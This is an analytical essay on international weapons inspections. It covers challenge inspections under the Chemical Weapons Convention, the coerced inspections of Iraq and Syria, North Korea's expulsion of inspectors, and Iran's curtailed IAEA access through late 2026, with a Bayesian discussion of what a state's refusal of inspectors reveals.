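The threat of on-demand inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention may have deterred some states from violating it, but it can't have worked as well as the record of zero requests might suggest. Supporters can argue that if inspectors can go anywhere, a government has less reason to build a secret plant, and there is then nothing to inspect. Perfect deterrence would explain the absence of requests, but so would members being afraid to make them. If deterrence were perfect, there should also be few serious accusations, yet the United States repeatedly accused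 Iran of violating the convention and never requested an inspection. Nor did any member request one in Syria, where investigators blamed the government for chemical attacks carried out after it joined the convention in 2013.

Fear of retaliation explains the American behaviour towards Iran better. A government that sends inspectors to a rival's military base can expect a request to inspect one of its own, and the United States has many sensitive bases. Cuba had already accused the Americans of violating the convention at Guantánamo Bay. John Bolton, then the State Department's senior arms control official, complained in January 2002 that some members treated a request for an inspection as an abuse of political power. A government that made the first request would face that charge as well as a possible counter-request.

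The accuser also has to consider that inspectors may find nothing. Tucker thinks they are unlikely to find filled chemical shells and more likely to find discrepancies that together suggest a violation. Suppose that a government is 80 percent sure that a plant makes weapons, and that inspectors would find convincing evidence half the time if it did. If they found none, the government should still be about 67 percent sure. But the host could claim that the report cleared it, and the accuser would find it harder to win support for sanctions. A government that doubts the inspectors' chances may therefore prefer to leave its accusation unresolved, and the protections that managed access gives the host add to this worry.

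Intelligence agencies have their own reason to hold back. Even a request that leaves out secret information names a place, and the host may work out who or what revealed it. If the source is an engineer at the plant, the request could put that person in danger.

Members also have milder options. A government can ask another to explain itself, and the other must answer within ten days. In October 2021, 45 members used this procedure to question Russia about the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Russia answered with questions of its own, which shows the limits of the procedure. But asking put little burden on the 45 members and exposed none of their own sites to inspection.

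These explanations are compatible, and the public record can't show how much each one contributed. If the American accusation against Iran was true, deterrence had failed in that case, but fear of retaliation, the risk of finding nothing and the protection of sources all fit it. These problems would need different remedies. Better-trained inspectors would be less likely to miss something, but they would not reduce the fear of retaliation and might increase it.

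Practice might help with the first problem. By 2002 Brazil, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Sweden, Switzerland, Britain and the United States had held trial challenge inspections with teams of roughly ten, but a large military or industrial site could need many more people. Participants in a workshop that Tucker organised considered a hypothetical inspection of a 700-acre chemical complex by a team of 30. In the scenario, most seats on commercial flights had already been sold, and the OPCW had to cut routine inspections to pay for the trip. The scenario shows how an inspection that no government can veto might still arrive late. The first member to request an inspection would take that risk on behalf of all the others. Yet some officials and analysts were already worried that the procedure would lose its power to deter unless someone used it soon.

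### When a private company owns the site

A government can promise access to its own arsenals, but companies own most of the sites the OPCW now visits. Treaties bind states, so before foreign inspectors can enter a private plant, national law must specify who may admit them and what happens if the owner refuses.

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and American negotiators made sure the Chemical Weapons Convention took account of it. Under paragraph 41 of Part X, a host must give the greatest access it can, "taking into account any constitutional obligations" about searches and property. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site commentary concludes that the United States would not violate the convention if its courts limited an inspection on constitutional grounds. It also suggests drawing a site's boundary partly on public land so that inspectors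 can patrol it without crossing private property.

Congress set the domestic procedure in the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998. Officials first ask the owner for permission. If the owner refuses a routine inspection, they seek an administrative warrant from a judge, which doesn't require suspicion of wrongdoing by the company. For a challenge inspection, they need a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause to believe that evidence of a violation is there.

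The second requirement could be hard to meet. The accusing state may keep its intelligence secret, so a request could satisfy the convention and still contain too little to persuade an American judge. If Iran named a private laboratory in New Jersey and withheld its sources, federal lawyers would have to argue for a search of an American company based on a hostile government's accusation. If they failed, the United States would still have to try to address the suspicion in other ways, such as with company records or samples taken outside the fence. But it could say that it had complied with the convention even though a private owner and a judge had kept the inspectors out.

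The delay in passing the law and writing the rules had a similar effect. The government published its proposed rules on sampling, records and inspections, *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations* (1999), in the Federal Register that July, more than two years after the convention came into force.

The 1998 act also lets the President refuse any inspection that may threaten national security. This power is harder to reconcile with the convention than the warrant rules are. Paragraph 41 allows a host to take measures to protect national security during an inspection. According to the American commentary, these can include closing parts of a site, but a member has no right to refuse a challenge inspection altogether. Under the law of treaties, a state can't use its domestic law to excuse a breach. If a President turned away a whole team, the United States would therefore be violating the convention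 on the government's own earlier reading, even though the act allows the refusal.

No President has had to make that choice about a challenge inspection. Still, the clause matters to other members, because the United States could hardly object if Iran or Russia claimed the same exemption. It also weakens the American argument that inspections should be automatic.

Inspectors can test samples at an American plant with their own equipment, but because of the ban on sending samples abroad, any better-equipped laboratory they use has to be in the United States. The accusing state would then have to trust an American laboratory's findings about an American plant. Companies have reason to like the ban, since a competitor with a good laboratory can learn a lot from a few grams of a product.

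The industry was worried about trade secrets well before the convention existed. Carnahan's *Chemical Arms Control, Trade Secrets, and the Constitution* reported in 1991 that the main American trade association supported a global ban but warned that losing a trade secret could cripple a large company and destroy a small one. The negotiators had already proposed dividing information into four classes and forbidding inspectors to take the most sensitive kind, such as plant blueprints, off the premises.

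Carnahan thought that rules like these would fail without penalties. The OPCW can dismiss an inspector who sells secrets or withhold his pay, but it can't send him to prison, and a competitor might offer enough to make up for a lost job. A national court could imprison him, but inspectors, like diplomats, have immunity for their official work. Carnahan suggested that the OPCW adopt a clear policy of waiving immunity whenever a state produced credible evidence of spying. He acknowledged that a host might invent such evidence to frighten thorough inspectors. The final text leaves the decision to the Director-General, who may waive immunity if keeping it would obstruct justice and waiving it would not harm the convention.

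That gives companies some protection, but only if someone notices the theft. A stolen recipe may appear years later in a rival's product, with nothing to connect it to an inspector's visit.

### Bases on another country's soil

A site can have two hosts if one state runs a military base in another. The convention makes each member responsible for places under its "jurisdiction or control", which include bases abroad according to the American commentary. If both states are members, the state that runs the base is the inspected state, and the state where the base is located must help the inspectors reach it. Either state can object in advance to particular inspectors.

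Guantánamo Bay would be an unusual case because the United States controls the base but Cuba is the territorial state, and both belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention. If Cuba had requested an inspection, it would have had to help the inspectors reach the base it was accusing the United States of misusing, while the United States negotiated what they could see.

If the territorial state has not joined the convention, the member that runs the base must try to get the inspectors in and, if it fails, show that it tried. The later test-ban treaty has almost the same rule. If a non-member runs a base on a member's territory, the member must try to arrange access to a place it doesn't control. The convention's definitions, published by the Federation of American Scientists, don't count that member as the inspected state.

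Private property abroad was harder to deal with. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site commentary, negotiators could not agree on whether a state "controls" a chemical agent that a company it partly owns develops in another country. They avoided the question by applying "control" to places instead of objects. A company's foreign plant is therefore mainly the responsibility of the country where it stands. If that country is not a member, the company's home government has no general duty to get inspectors in. Few plants fall into this gap, because only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are outside the convention. The gap would be much wider under an AI agreement that began with a handful of states, since their companies could build data centres in almost any other country.

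## Consent given under threat

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013 because the United States was threatening to bomb it. Iraq had accepted weapons inspectors in 1991 after losing a war. Both governments formally consented, but neither would have done so without the threat of force. The threats got inspectors into both countries and led to the destruction of large stocks of weapons, but neither government gave an account of its weapons that others could rely on.

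### What the Security Council demanded of Iraq

In April 1991, weeks after an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, the UN Security Council set the terms of the ceasefire in Resolution 687. Iraq had to declare its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres and any material it could use in a nuclear weapon. It also had to let international inspectors remove or destroy them. The Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) for most of this work and gave the nuclear part to the IAEA. Iraq could not freely sell its oil until the Council agreed that it had complied.

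The inspectors in Iraq had more power than any treaty gives inspectors. Edward Ifft, a former deputy director of the American inspection agency, writes in the Arms Control Association's *Iraq and the Value of On-Site Inspections* that their powers were almost unlimited and included the right to destroy illegal items immediately. The inspectors also searched for Iraqi records and sometimes removed them, which was routine in police work but new in arms control.

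Iraq lied to the inspectors from the start, hiding parts of its nuclear programme and most of its biological one. It secretly destroyed some weapons in the summer of 1991 and kept poor records, so inspectors could never fully check its later claims about what it had owned. They still found a great deal. By UNSCOM's count, it supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions and about 690 tonnes of chemical agents. In 1996 it demolished Al Hakam, a plant where Iraq had made anthrax for weapons. The IAEA dismantled a nuclear programme that had come very close to producing a bomb.

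Inspectors had traced Iraq's imports of growth medium for bacteria and extracted a partial admission in July 1995, before Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected later that year after a family quarrel. Coe and Vaynman therefore overstate the role of luck when they say the hidden programmes came to light only because he defected. But the defection led to a much fuller admission, and it gave Washington good reason to doubt that inspectors could find whatever Iraq was still hiding.

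### Palaces and bodyguards

Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to places connected with Saddam's personal security, according to Coe and Vaynman, who draw on research by Gregory Koblentz. His palaces were big and numerous enough to conceal weapons work, so inspectors had to see them. But he also lived in them, and a visitor could learn how his guards protected him. Iraq's Special Security Office both hid the weapons programmes and protected Saddam, so inspectors who wanted to interview the people who hid weapons had to interview his bodyguards.

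Saddam had good reason to worry about inspections, because the United States was running a covert campaign to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. On captured tapes, Saddam and his officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would put the regime at risk. The inspectors' search for records may have added to these worries. Ifft suggests that some of Iraq's most outrageous behaviour came from fear that inspectors would come across defence plans, financial papers or personal information about the leaders.

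In February 1998 the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, negotiated a compromise under which diplomats would accompany inspectors to eight presidential sites. This form of managed access lasted about six months. Iraq stopped cooperating with new inspections in August and ended all cooperation with UNSCOM in October. It backed down in November under threat of air strikes, but in December UNSCOM reported that Iraq was still not cooperating fully. UNSCOM withdrew its inspectors because bombing was imminent, and the United States and Britain then bombed Iraq for four days. Iraq refused to let the inspectors back in, but it had not expelled them, contrary to a common claim.

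Within weeks, American newspapers were reporting the espionage. UNSCOM never recovered, and the Security Council replaced it a year later with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Its head, Hans Blix, promised that if he found any of his staff working for other agencies he would "throw them out".

### The return in 2002 and the war

By the autumn of 2002, the United States was openly preparing to invade. Iraq agreed to readmit inspectors, and in November Resolution 1441 gave it a last chance to comply. This time the threat secured good access, and the inspectors visited a presidential palace in Baghdad within days of starting. In January 2003 Blix told the Security Council that Iraq had let his teams into every site they asked to see, nearly always promptly, although he was less satisfied with its answers about missing weapons.

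Giving inspectors access no longer made much difference in Washington. Just before the inspections began, Vice President Dick Cheney had called them "at best useless". On 5 February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell showed the Council pictures of what he said were decontamination trucks at a chemical weapons site. According to the Arms Control Association article, they were probably water trucks, and inspectors had already seen them up close. Blix and ElBaradei presented their own findings to the Council a week later but got less attention. The UN withdrew the inspectors in March, and the invasion began two days later.

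The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, concluded that Iraq had no stocks of banned weapons and had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to restart them once sanctions ended. UN inspectors had found essentially the same thing with fewer people, less time and less access. Coe and Vaynman treat the Survey Group's work as proof that inspectors could have made Iraq fully transparent at modest cost. But the Survey Group worked in an occupied country whose government had collapsed, so it didn't need a host's consent.

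Pressure disarmed Iraq, and Ifft thinks that fear of the inspectors also kept it from resuming some programmes. Sanctions probably helped, though their effect is hard to separate from that of the inspectors. But pressure did not produce a reliable record. The inspectors could confirm that Iraq had destroyed a particular shell, but not that it had no others.

### Why obstruct inspectors with nothing to find?

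Investigators after the war mostly thought that Saddam was bluffing. Iraq had fought Iran from 1980 to 1988 and had used chemical weapons against it, so he might have wanted Iran, or enemies at home, to suspect that he still had some. Coe and Vaynman disagree, and think he was protecting his regime from the United States.

Bluffing could explain Iraq's vague answers, but it doesn't explain why the obstruction was concentrated at palaces and security offices, since turning inspectors away from any large factory would have kept Iran uncertain. The tapes also support Coe and Vaynman. The location of the obstruction is weaker evidence than it seems, because the Special Security Office had hidden real weapons. An Iraq that was still hiding weapons would have obstructed inspectors there too, and for the first few years Iraq was hiding them. Protecting the regime is the best explanation of what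 Iraq did after about 1996, and Saddam may have welcomed Iran's uncertainty as a side benefit.

Iraq also had little reason to think that full cooperation would be rewarded. In March 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that sanctions should end once Iraq had met its obligations on weapons. The following year Congress made it American policy to support Saddam's removal. A threat gives a government a reason to comply only if compliance would end the threat. Similarly, in Coe and Vaynman's model, a host keeps its promise because it would lose a reward by cheating, and Iraq could doubt that it would receive any reward.

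Iraq opened its palaces to inspectors in the winter of 2002 and the United States invaded anyway, which casts some doubt on their claim that, without the danger to his regime, Saddam would have opened everything and there would have been no war. They could correctly answer that four months of visits fell far short of the permanent, complete coverage they have in mind, but a government that has decided to remove another may not wait for it.

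### How much a refusal proves

Senior American officials took Iraq's refusals as evidence that it was hiding weapons. Some intelligence analysts pointed out that it might also be protecting the regime. Both views can be put into numbers with Bayes' rule, which gives the chance that a state is violating an agreement once it has refused an inspection:

chance of violation after a refusal = (p × v) / [p × v + (1 − p) × i]

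Here p is the chance of a violation as judged before the refusal, v is how often violators refuse, and i is how often innocent states refuse. If p is 30 percent, v is 90 percent and i is 10 percent, the chance of a violation given a refusal is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07), or about 79 percent. Only i varies in the next table. The last column gives the chance of a violation if the host agrees to the inspection, before anyone has looked inside.

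| How often innocent states refuse | Chance of violation after a refusal | Chance of violation after the host agrees |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 79 percent | 5 percent |
| 50 percent | 44 percent | 8 percent |
| 90 percent | 30 percent | 30 percent |

The rule that refusal suggests guilt is therefore sound when innocent states have little reason to refuse. It is much weaker when they have other secrets to protect, and in the last row a refusal provides no information about guilt. The rate at which innocent hosts refuse can also differ between sites in the same country. If an innocent host would refuse entry to a fertiliser plant 10 percent of the time and to the leader's home 50 percent of the time, a refusal at the plant is far more suspicious.

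Counting refusals can overstate the evidence of a violation when the refusals share a cause. Suppose a host turns inspectors away from five palaces. If the refusals were independent, the 50 percent figure would imply an 89 percent chance of a violation. But if the host refused all five to protect the same man, the last four add almost no evidence, and the chance stays close to 44 percent. Iraq's obstruction went on for years and looked like overwhelming evidence partly because it was repeated.

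How people interpret a refusal or a clean inspection also depends on what they already believed. American intelligence agencies concluded in 1997, 1999 and 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons, and according to Coe and Vaynman they relied almost entirely on presumption. Iraq was good at hiding things, so the lack of direct evidence didn't surprise them. Using the 50 percent figure, an official who started out 90 percent sure of Iraq's guilt would be 94 percent sure after one refusal. If he expected inspectors to find nothing even in a guilty Iraq, a clean inspection could hardly change his mind either. Blix objected to a related mistake when he said "you cannot say that, simply because something is unaccounted for, it exists".

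Threats affect these numbers in two ways. They worsen the consequences of refusal, so an innocent state should refuse less often. But they also make it more dangerous to admit inspectors if the threatening government can obtain what the inspectors learn. The United States was threatening the Iraqi regime, and the CIA had people in the inspection teams, so pressure may have made an innocent refusal more likely.

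A violator that trusts its hiding places might even refuse inspections less often than an innocent state that wants to keep inspectors out of a palace. Some violators do let inspectors in, as Syria did. If violators refused 30 percent of the time and innocent states 50 percent, a refusal should lower an initial 30 percent estimate of the chance of a violation to about 20 percent.

### Syria declares part of its arsenal

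On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a group of suburbs of Damascus. Arab News' *Syria destroys chemical weapons for first time since 2014* gives estimates of the death toll from 1,144 to 1,466. The United States blamed Bashar al-Assad's government and threatened air strikes. The government denied responsibility. The United States then agreed with Russia, Assad's main ally, on a plan to dismantle Syria's chemical arsenal, and Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention on 14 September. The Times of Israel's *Syria has started destroying Assad-era chemical weapon materials, UN envoy says* reports that Syria acted under Russian and American pressure and to avert the strikes.

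Assad's government declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Ships had carried them out of the country by June 2014, during a civil war, and other states then destroyed them. The OPCW also verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria had declared. Three weeks of threats brought this about after Syria had refused for years to join the convention.

But the declaration was false. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), a monthly report to its members, says that inspectors have raised 26 issues about the declaration since 2014 and resolved seven. The remaining 19 involve large quantities of chemical agents and munitions that Syria may never have declared. Assad's officials usually met the inspectors but kept changing their account. From 2021 they also refused a visa to the inspectors' chief technical expert, which stalled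 the talks.

Syria also went on using chemical weapons after joining the convention. The United States bombed Syrian targets in 2017 and again, with Britain and France, in 2018. In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind three attacks in March 2017, along with everything else it still had. Syria did not comply, and in April 2021 the members suspended its voting rights, which they had never done to any state. Neither the strikes, the deadline nor the suspension produced an accurate declaration.

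Threats worked in 2013 because both sides could tell whether Syria was doing what the United States wanted. Inspectors could weigh the chemicals at the port and watch the machinery being cut up. It is much harder to force a government to hand over a secret bomb, because the government can deny having one and the other side can't be sure it is lying. The threat also weakened once the declared stockpile was gone. The Security Council had said it would impose measures under Chapter VII if Syria broke its promises, but Russia could veto them and did so in 2017.

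### After the fall of Assad

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and OPCW teams began visiting sites again in March 2025. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the new authorities gave them visas, escorts and full access to sites and staff (Global Issues, *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria’s chemical weapons stockpile*, 2025). Teams interviewed former weapons experts and received dozens of boxes of documents. They also found two chemical warfare agents in samples from buried barrels.

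In May 2026 a team searching undeclared sites in northern and central Syria found dozens of hidden bombs and rockets. Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta. In June the government corrected the declaration it had inherited and added a production facility, two storage facilities and munitions, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. Syria regained its full rights in the OPCW on 9 July. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first chemical munitions destroyed in Syria under their supervision since 2014.

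Syria is unusually good evidence that willingness matters, because the government changed while the treaty and the inspectorate stayed the same. The new government also had something to gain from cooperating. It wanted its rights restored and needed foreign help. It has good reason to expose Assad's crimes, since doing so doesn't incriminate its own leaders, whereas Assad's officials would have had to confess to their own crimes.

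Russia doesn't accept all the findings. Its UN ambassador said in September that he had "reasonable doubts" about what the OPCW attributes to Assad's government, and he accused the organization's staff of looking for hidden weapons to blame that government (The National, *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era*, 2026). His objection is harder to sustain now that inspectors have found bombs and verified that the Syrian authorities destroyed them. At the same meeting, Russia commended Syria's progress.

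The threats of 2013 may have made Assad give up most of his chemical arsenal, since 42 bombs are few compared with 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Nobody can be sure yet, because the OPCW has information about more than 100 further locations that may have been involved in the programme, and its teams had visited just over 20 places by May 2026. Fighting in the region had forced them to leave in March and suspend their work for several weeks. Syria's UN ambassador says that Israeli attacks have also halted destruction work and led to cancelled visits.

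Even a willing host can't always provide what inspectors need. Syria's foreign minister, Asaad al-Shaibani, has mentioned land mines, damaged sites and records that Assad's officials hid or destroyed. After Syria reported a site near Aleppo to the OPCW, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from it, and the army opened an investigation.

The OPCW's Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, gave members its latest assessment of Syria on 24 November 2026. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) quotes her as seeing "important progress". The Syrian state news agency SANA's account of her speech, *منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية تشيد بتعاون سوريا في تدمير أسلحة*, reports that earlier that month a team had identified what was probably equipment for making or using chemical weapons. She and Syrian ministers had agreed to speed up the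 work. Arab News' *Syria outlines efforts to tackle Assad chemical weapons legacy at OPCW meeting* reports that, in meetings alongside the same conference, Syria's delegation asked for a timetable for finishing the inspections and ending the special measures against it. Setting a date will be difficult while inspectors are still finding things that Assad's government never declared.

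## When a host withdraws its consent

Inspectors saw much more of Syria after its government changed. In North Korea, where the same family stayed in power, access shrank. The government refused an inspection in 1993 and expelled inspectors in 2002 and again in 2009.

The dispute began over how much plutonium North Korea had separated. In May 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams in a single run in 1990. Inspectors collected particles at Yongbyon for laboratories to test. One form of plutonium decays into americium at a known rate, so the amount of americium in a particle shows when the plutonium was last purified. The tests indicated runs in 1989, 1990 and 1991, so North Korea might have had more plutonium than it declared. American satellite photographs also showed two nearby sites that looked like disguised stores for waste from the separation.

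Routine inspectors had no right to visit either place. But the standard safeguards agreement lets the IAEA request a special inspection when the host's information and the results of routine visits aren't enough for the agency to do its job. The host has to agree to the access. If it won't, the agency's 35-country Board of Governors can declare the matter essential and urgent, and the host must then comply without delay. Hans Blix, who then ran the IAEA, requested a special inspection on 9 February 1993, and the Board gave North Korea a month to accept. On 12 March North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT. There is no public record since then of the agency formally demanding a special inspection from an unwilling host.

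After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June 1993, a day before it would have taken effect, but the inspection still never happened. In May 1994, operators began unloading about 8,000 fuel rods from the Yongbyon reactor. The IAEA wanted to set some aside because a rod's radioactivity and its position in the core together show how long it has been there, and so whether the operators had secretly replaced the fuel before. North Korea refused and mixed up the rods. Within weeks, much of the evidence was gone, and no amount of later access would let inspectors reconstruct the fuel's history.

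In October 1994 the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea froze its plutonium plants in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors, and both sides put off the question of how much plutonium it had already made. IAEA inspectors watched the freeze for eight years, until the United States accused North Korea of a secret uranium programme and the oil deliveries stopped. North Korea began removing seals and disabling cameras in late December 2002, and the last inspectors left about ten days later, on 31 December. It then separated the plutonium in the stored fuel rods, enough for several bombs, and carried out its first nuclear test in October 2006. Inspectors returned in 2007 under a new agreement but had to leave again in April 2009, a month before North Korea's second test.

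### What inspectors lose, and how soon

| What inspectors rely on | When access ends | If they return |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras | The record stops when somebody switches them off, or when their storage or batteries run out | Nobody can film the missing months |
| Seals | An unbroken seal keeps its value, but inspectors usually can't tell from abroad whether it is unbroken | An intact seal shows at once that nobody opened the container |
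| Measurements of material | They remain correct only for the day on which inspectors made them | Inspectors can measure again, if they can find all the material |
| Visits to workshops that make equipment | The number of unrecorded items can grow every month | Inspectors depend on the host's own records |

A short gap in access can break inspectors' continuity of knowledge. How much the gap matters depends on whether the host can add to what the inspectors were watching. For example, if a host's workshops could be making anywhere from 50 to 150 centrifuges a month, the inspectors' estimate of the total would be uncertain by 1,200 machines after one year without access and by 6,000 after five. If the host has stopped adding to a stockpile, uncertainty about its size doesn't grow in this way, but the host can still move it.

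### The 24-day limit in the Iran deal

In 2015 Iran, six other governments and the European Union agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, which limited Iran's uranium enrichment in return for relief from sanctions. Under an ordinary safeguards agreement, a host can delay access indefinitely. The negotiators wanted to prevent this, so the plan set a limit of 24 days. If the IAEA suspected undeclared nuclear work somewhere and Iran's explanations didn't satisfy it, the agency could request access. Iran and the agency then had 14 days to settle the matter, by a visit or some other means. If they failed, a commission of the eight parties had seven days to decide what Iran must do, and Iran had three more days to do it.

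A decision needed five of the eight votes, and the United States, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union together had five. If Iran still refused, any of the other governments could start a process, which diplomats called snapback, that ended in the return of UN sanctions. A veto couldn't stop this, because the Security Council had to vote to keep the sanctions lifted, and a veto of that vote would bring them back.

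Critics said that 24 days gave Iran time to clean up. An earlier case suggests that traces of uranium would have been hard to remove. In 2003 Iran renovated Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran, and for months kept inspectors from taking samples there, but the samples they eventually took still contained particles of enriched uranium. Computer studies and tests with ordinary explosives, which a bomb programme also needs, leave much less behind.

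There is no public record of anyone using the 24-day procedure. In 2020 Iran refused access to two suspected sites for about seven months, and the IAEA took the dispute to its own Board. The United States had abandoned the deal in 2018, leaving the Western members of the commission with four of the five votes they needed.

### Iran reduces access, 2021 to 2025

In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, under a law its parliament passed after the assassination of a leading nuclear scientist. It also stopped following a rule that requires a state to hand over designs for a nuclear plant as soon as it decides to build one. The older version of the rule requires them only about 180 days before nuclear material arrives. Inspectors lost access to the workshops that made and tested centrifuges, and the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026) says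 the agency cannot tell how many centrifuges Iran now has.

For a while the cameras in these workshops kept recording, but Iran held the recordings and promised to release them only if sanctions ended. In June 2022, after the Board criticised it, Iran removed 27 cameras. The next year it withdrew the accreditation of several experienced inspectors. It had not reversed that decision by June 2024, according to UN News' *Iran’s uranium stockpile grows following three years of denied access* (2024). Inspectors could still visit the declared enrichment plants, so the agency knew how much enriched uranium Iran had, but it lost track of the equipment.

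The IAEA's Board found on 12 June 2025 that Iran had violated its safeguards agreement. The main reason, according to Al-Monitor (2026), was Iran's failure to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. On the same day, Iran told the agency about a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit it on 13 June but had to cancel when Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that day. The IAEA still doesn't know exactly where the plant is.

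### The strikes and the Cairo understanding

The attacks lasted until 24 June, and the United States struck three nuclear sites on the 22nd. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (September 2025), the agency stopped its inspections, with Iran's agreement, when the bombing began, and had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety by the end of the month. On 2 July Iran enacted a law that suspended cooperation until its Supreme National Security Council decided that certain conditions had been met. The law helped keep inspectors out after the bombing ended.

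The IAEA last estimated that Iran had, on 13 June 2025, 440.9 kg of its most dangerous material, uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of this, and the agency calculated the rest from the plants' operating records. In April 2026 Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said that inspectors had sealed about 440 kg on their last visit but that the agency "cannot confirm" (UN Geneva, 2026) it is still there. If inspectors could get to the seals and found them intact, that would settle much of the question.

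Iran may have moved some of the material. On the first day of the strikes, its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wrote to the agency that Iran would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials. Grossi replied that Iran had to declare any transfer.

A shortfall of less than a tenth of the uranium could be enough for a bomb. If all of it is enriched to 60 percent, about 42 kg contains the 25 kg of uranium-235 that the IAEA considers sufficient. Inspectors who returned and found 399 kg would have to work out whether the missing 42 kg had leaked from damaged containers, was buried under rubble, or had gone somewhere else. The agency aims to detect the loss of one bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within a month. It told Iran at the end of July 2025 that a check was overdue, and by November 2026 it had gone 17 months without one.

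In August 2025 Iran proposed that the IAEA request each visit to an undamaged plant separately. For damaged plants, Iran would submit a report within a month of a deal, and the two sides would then negotiate cooperation. The agency insisted on the existing safeguards agreement. On 9 September Grossi and Araghchi signed an understanding in Cairo. Its text is secret, but Grossi told the Board that it covered every facility, including reports on the bombed ones and the material in them (IAEA, 2025). Iran would follow the procedures in its new law, so its security council kept a role in deciding what happened next.

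A dispute over sanctions soon threatened the Cairo deal. Britain, France and Germany had started the snapback process in late August, and UN sanctions returned on 28 September. Iranian officials declared the deal void, and Iran formally ended it on 20 November, the day the Board passed another resolution.

How much the understanding achieved is hard to say. The IAEA had reported that month that Iran had taken no steps to implement it, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. But inspectors had already made ten visits to undamaged facilities in October and November, which the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. watchdog hasn’t been able to verify Iran’s stockpile* (2025) attributes to the Cairo talks. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) records that by 27 February 2026 they had visited every undamaged facility at least once,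 except a power plant in the early stages of construction. They had visited none of the damaged facilities, and the agency had received no report on them, which was what it needed most.

In early 2026, satellite images of the bombed sites showed regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent. The images couldn't show what the vehicles were carrying. The agency asked to go in and count the material, and Iran replied that the tunnels had been "subjected to illegal military attacks".

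### War and referral in 2026

Grossi advised at indirect talks between the United States and Iran in Geneva on 26 February. Two days later the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and the IAEA stopped its inspections for a second time. Its inspectors returned on 1 June for three days at Bushehr, a nuclear power station that runs on Russian fuel.

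A week after the Board passed a critical resolution on 10 June, Washington and Tehran signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war. Grossi then said that inspections would go ahead, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026), but renewed fighting prevented them. Najafi (2026), Iran's ambassador to the agency, gives his government's account in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, saying that the United States violated the memorandum after three weeks. In the three months before the Board's September meeting, Iran gave inspectors no access to any nuclear facility.

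On 9 September 2026 the Board referred Iran to the Security Council by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against. The joint American and European statement in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) says that the IAEA's statute required the Board to report the violation it had found in June 2025, but that the Board put off doing so at five meetings in a row to give Iran more time. It concludes that the delay had not improved Iran's cooperation. The record partly supports that conclusion, but Iran did open most of its undamaged sites while the Board was waiting, and stopped doing so after the February attacks.

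Inspectors returned to Bushehr on 12 September, three days after the vote, and stayed until the 15th. The referral probably had little to do with the visit, since the agency inspects the station about every three months and fuel enriched to 4.5 percent is of little concern to it. Bushehr was the only site they visited that quarter. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) describes it as the only Iranian facility inspected since "last June". If that means June 2025, the article omits the visits of the following autumn and winter.

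In November Iran told the IAEA that it would not discuss resuming inspections while the American president was threatening further attacks. Its deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, added that inspectors would not see the damaged sites until the war had ended for good and Iran's conditions had been met (Asharq Al-Awsat). At the Board's meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Najafi replied that they were blaming the victim (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). On 29 November Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the agency couldn't demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026).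 Grossi had said in June 2025 that nobody should ever attack a nuclear facility, but Iran wants the agency to condemn these particular attacks.

### Can a host suspend safeguards?

The IAEA holds that the safeguards agreement remains in force and that Iran can't suspend it under any circumstances. When Iran wrote in February 2026 that attacks and threats had made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable", Grossi answered that Iran could not make its cooperation depend on the removal of "perceived threats". The Board took the same view in its June resolution, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

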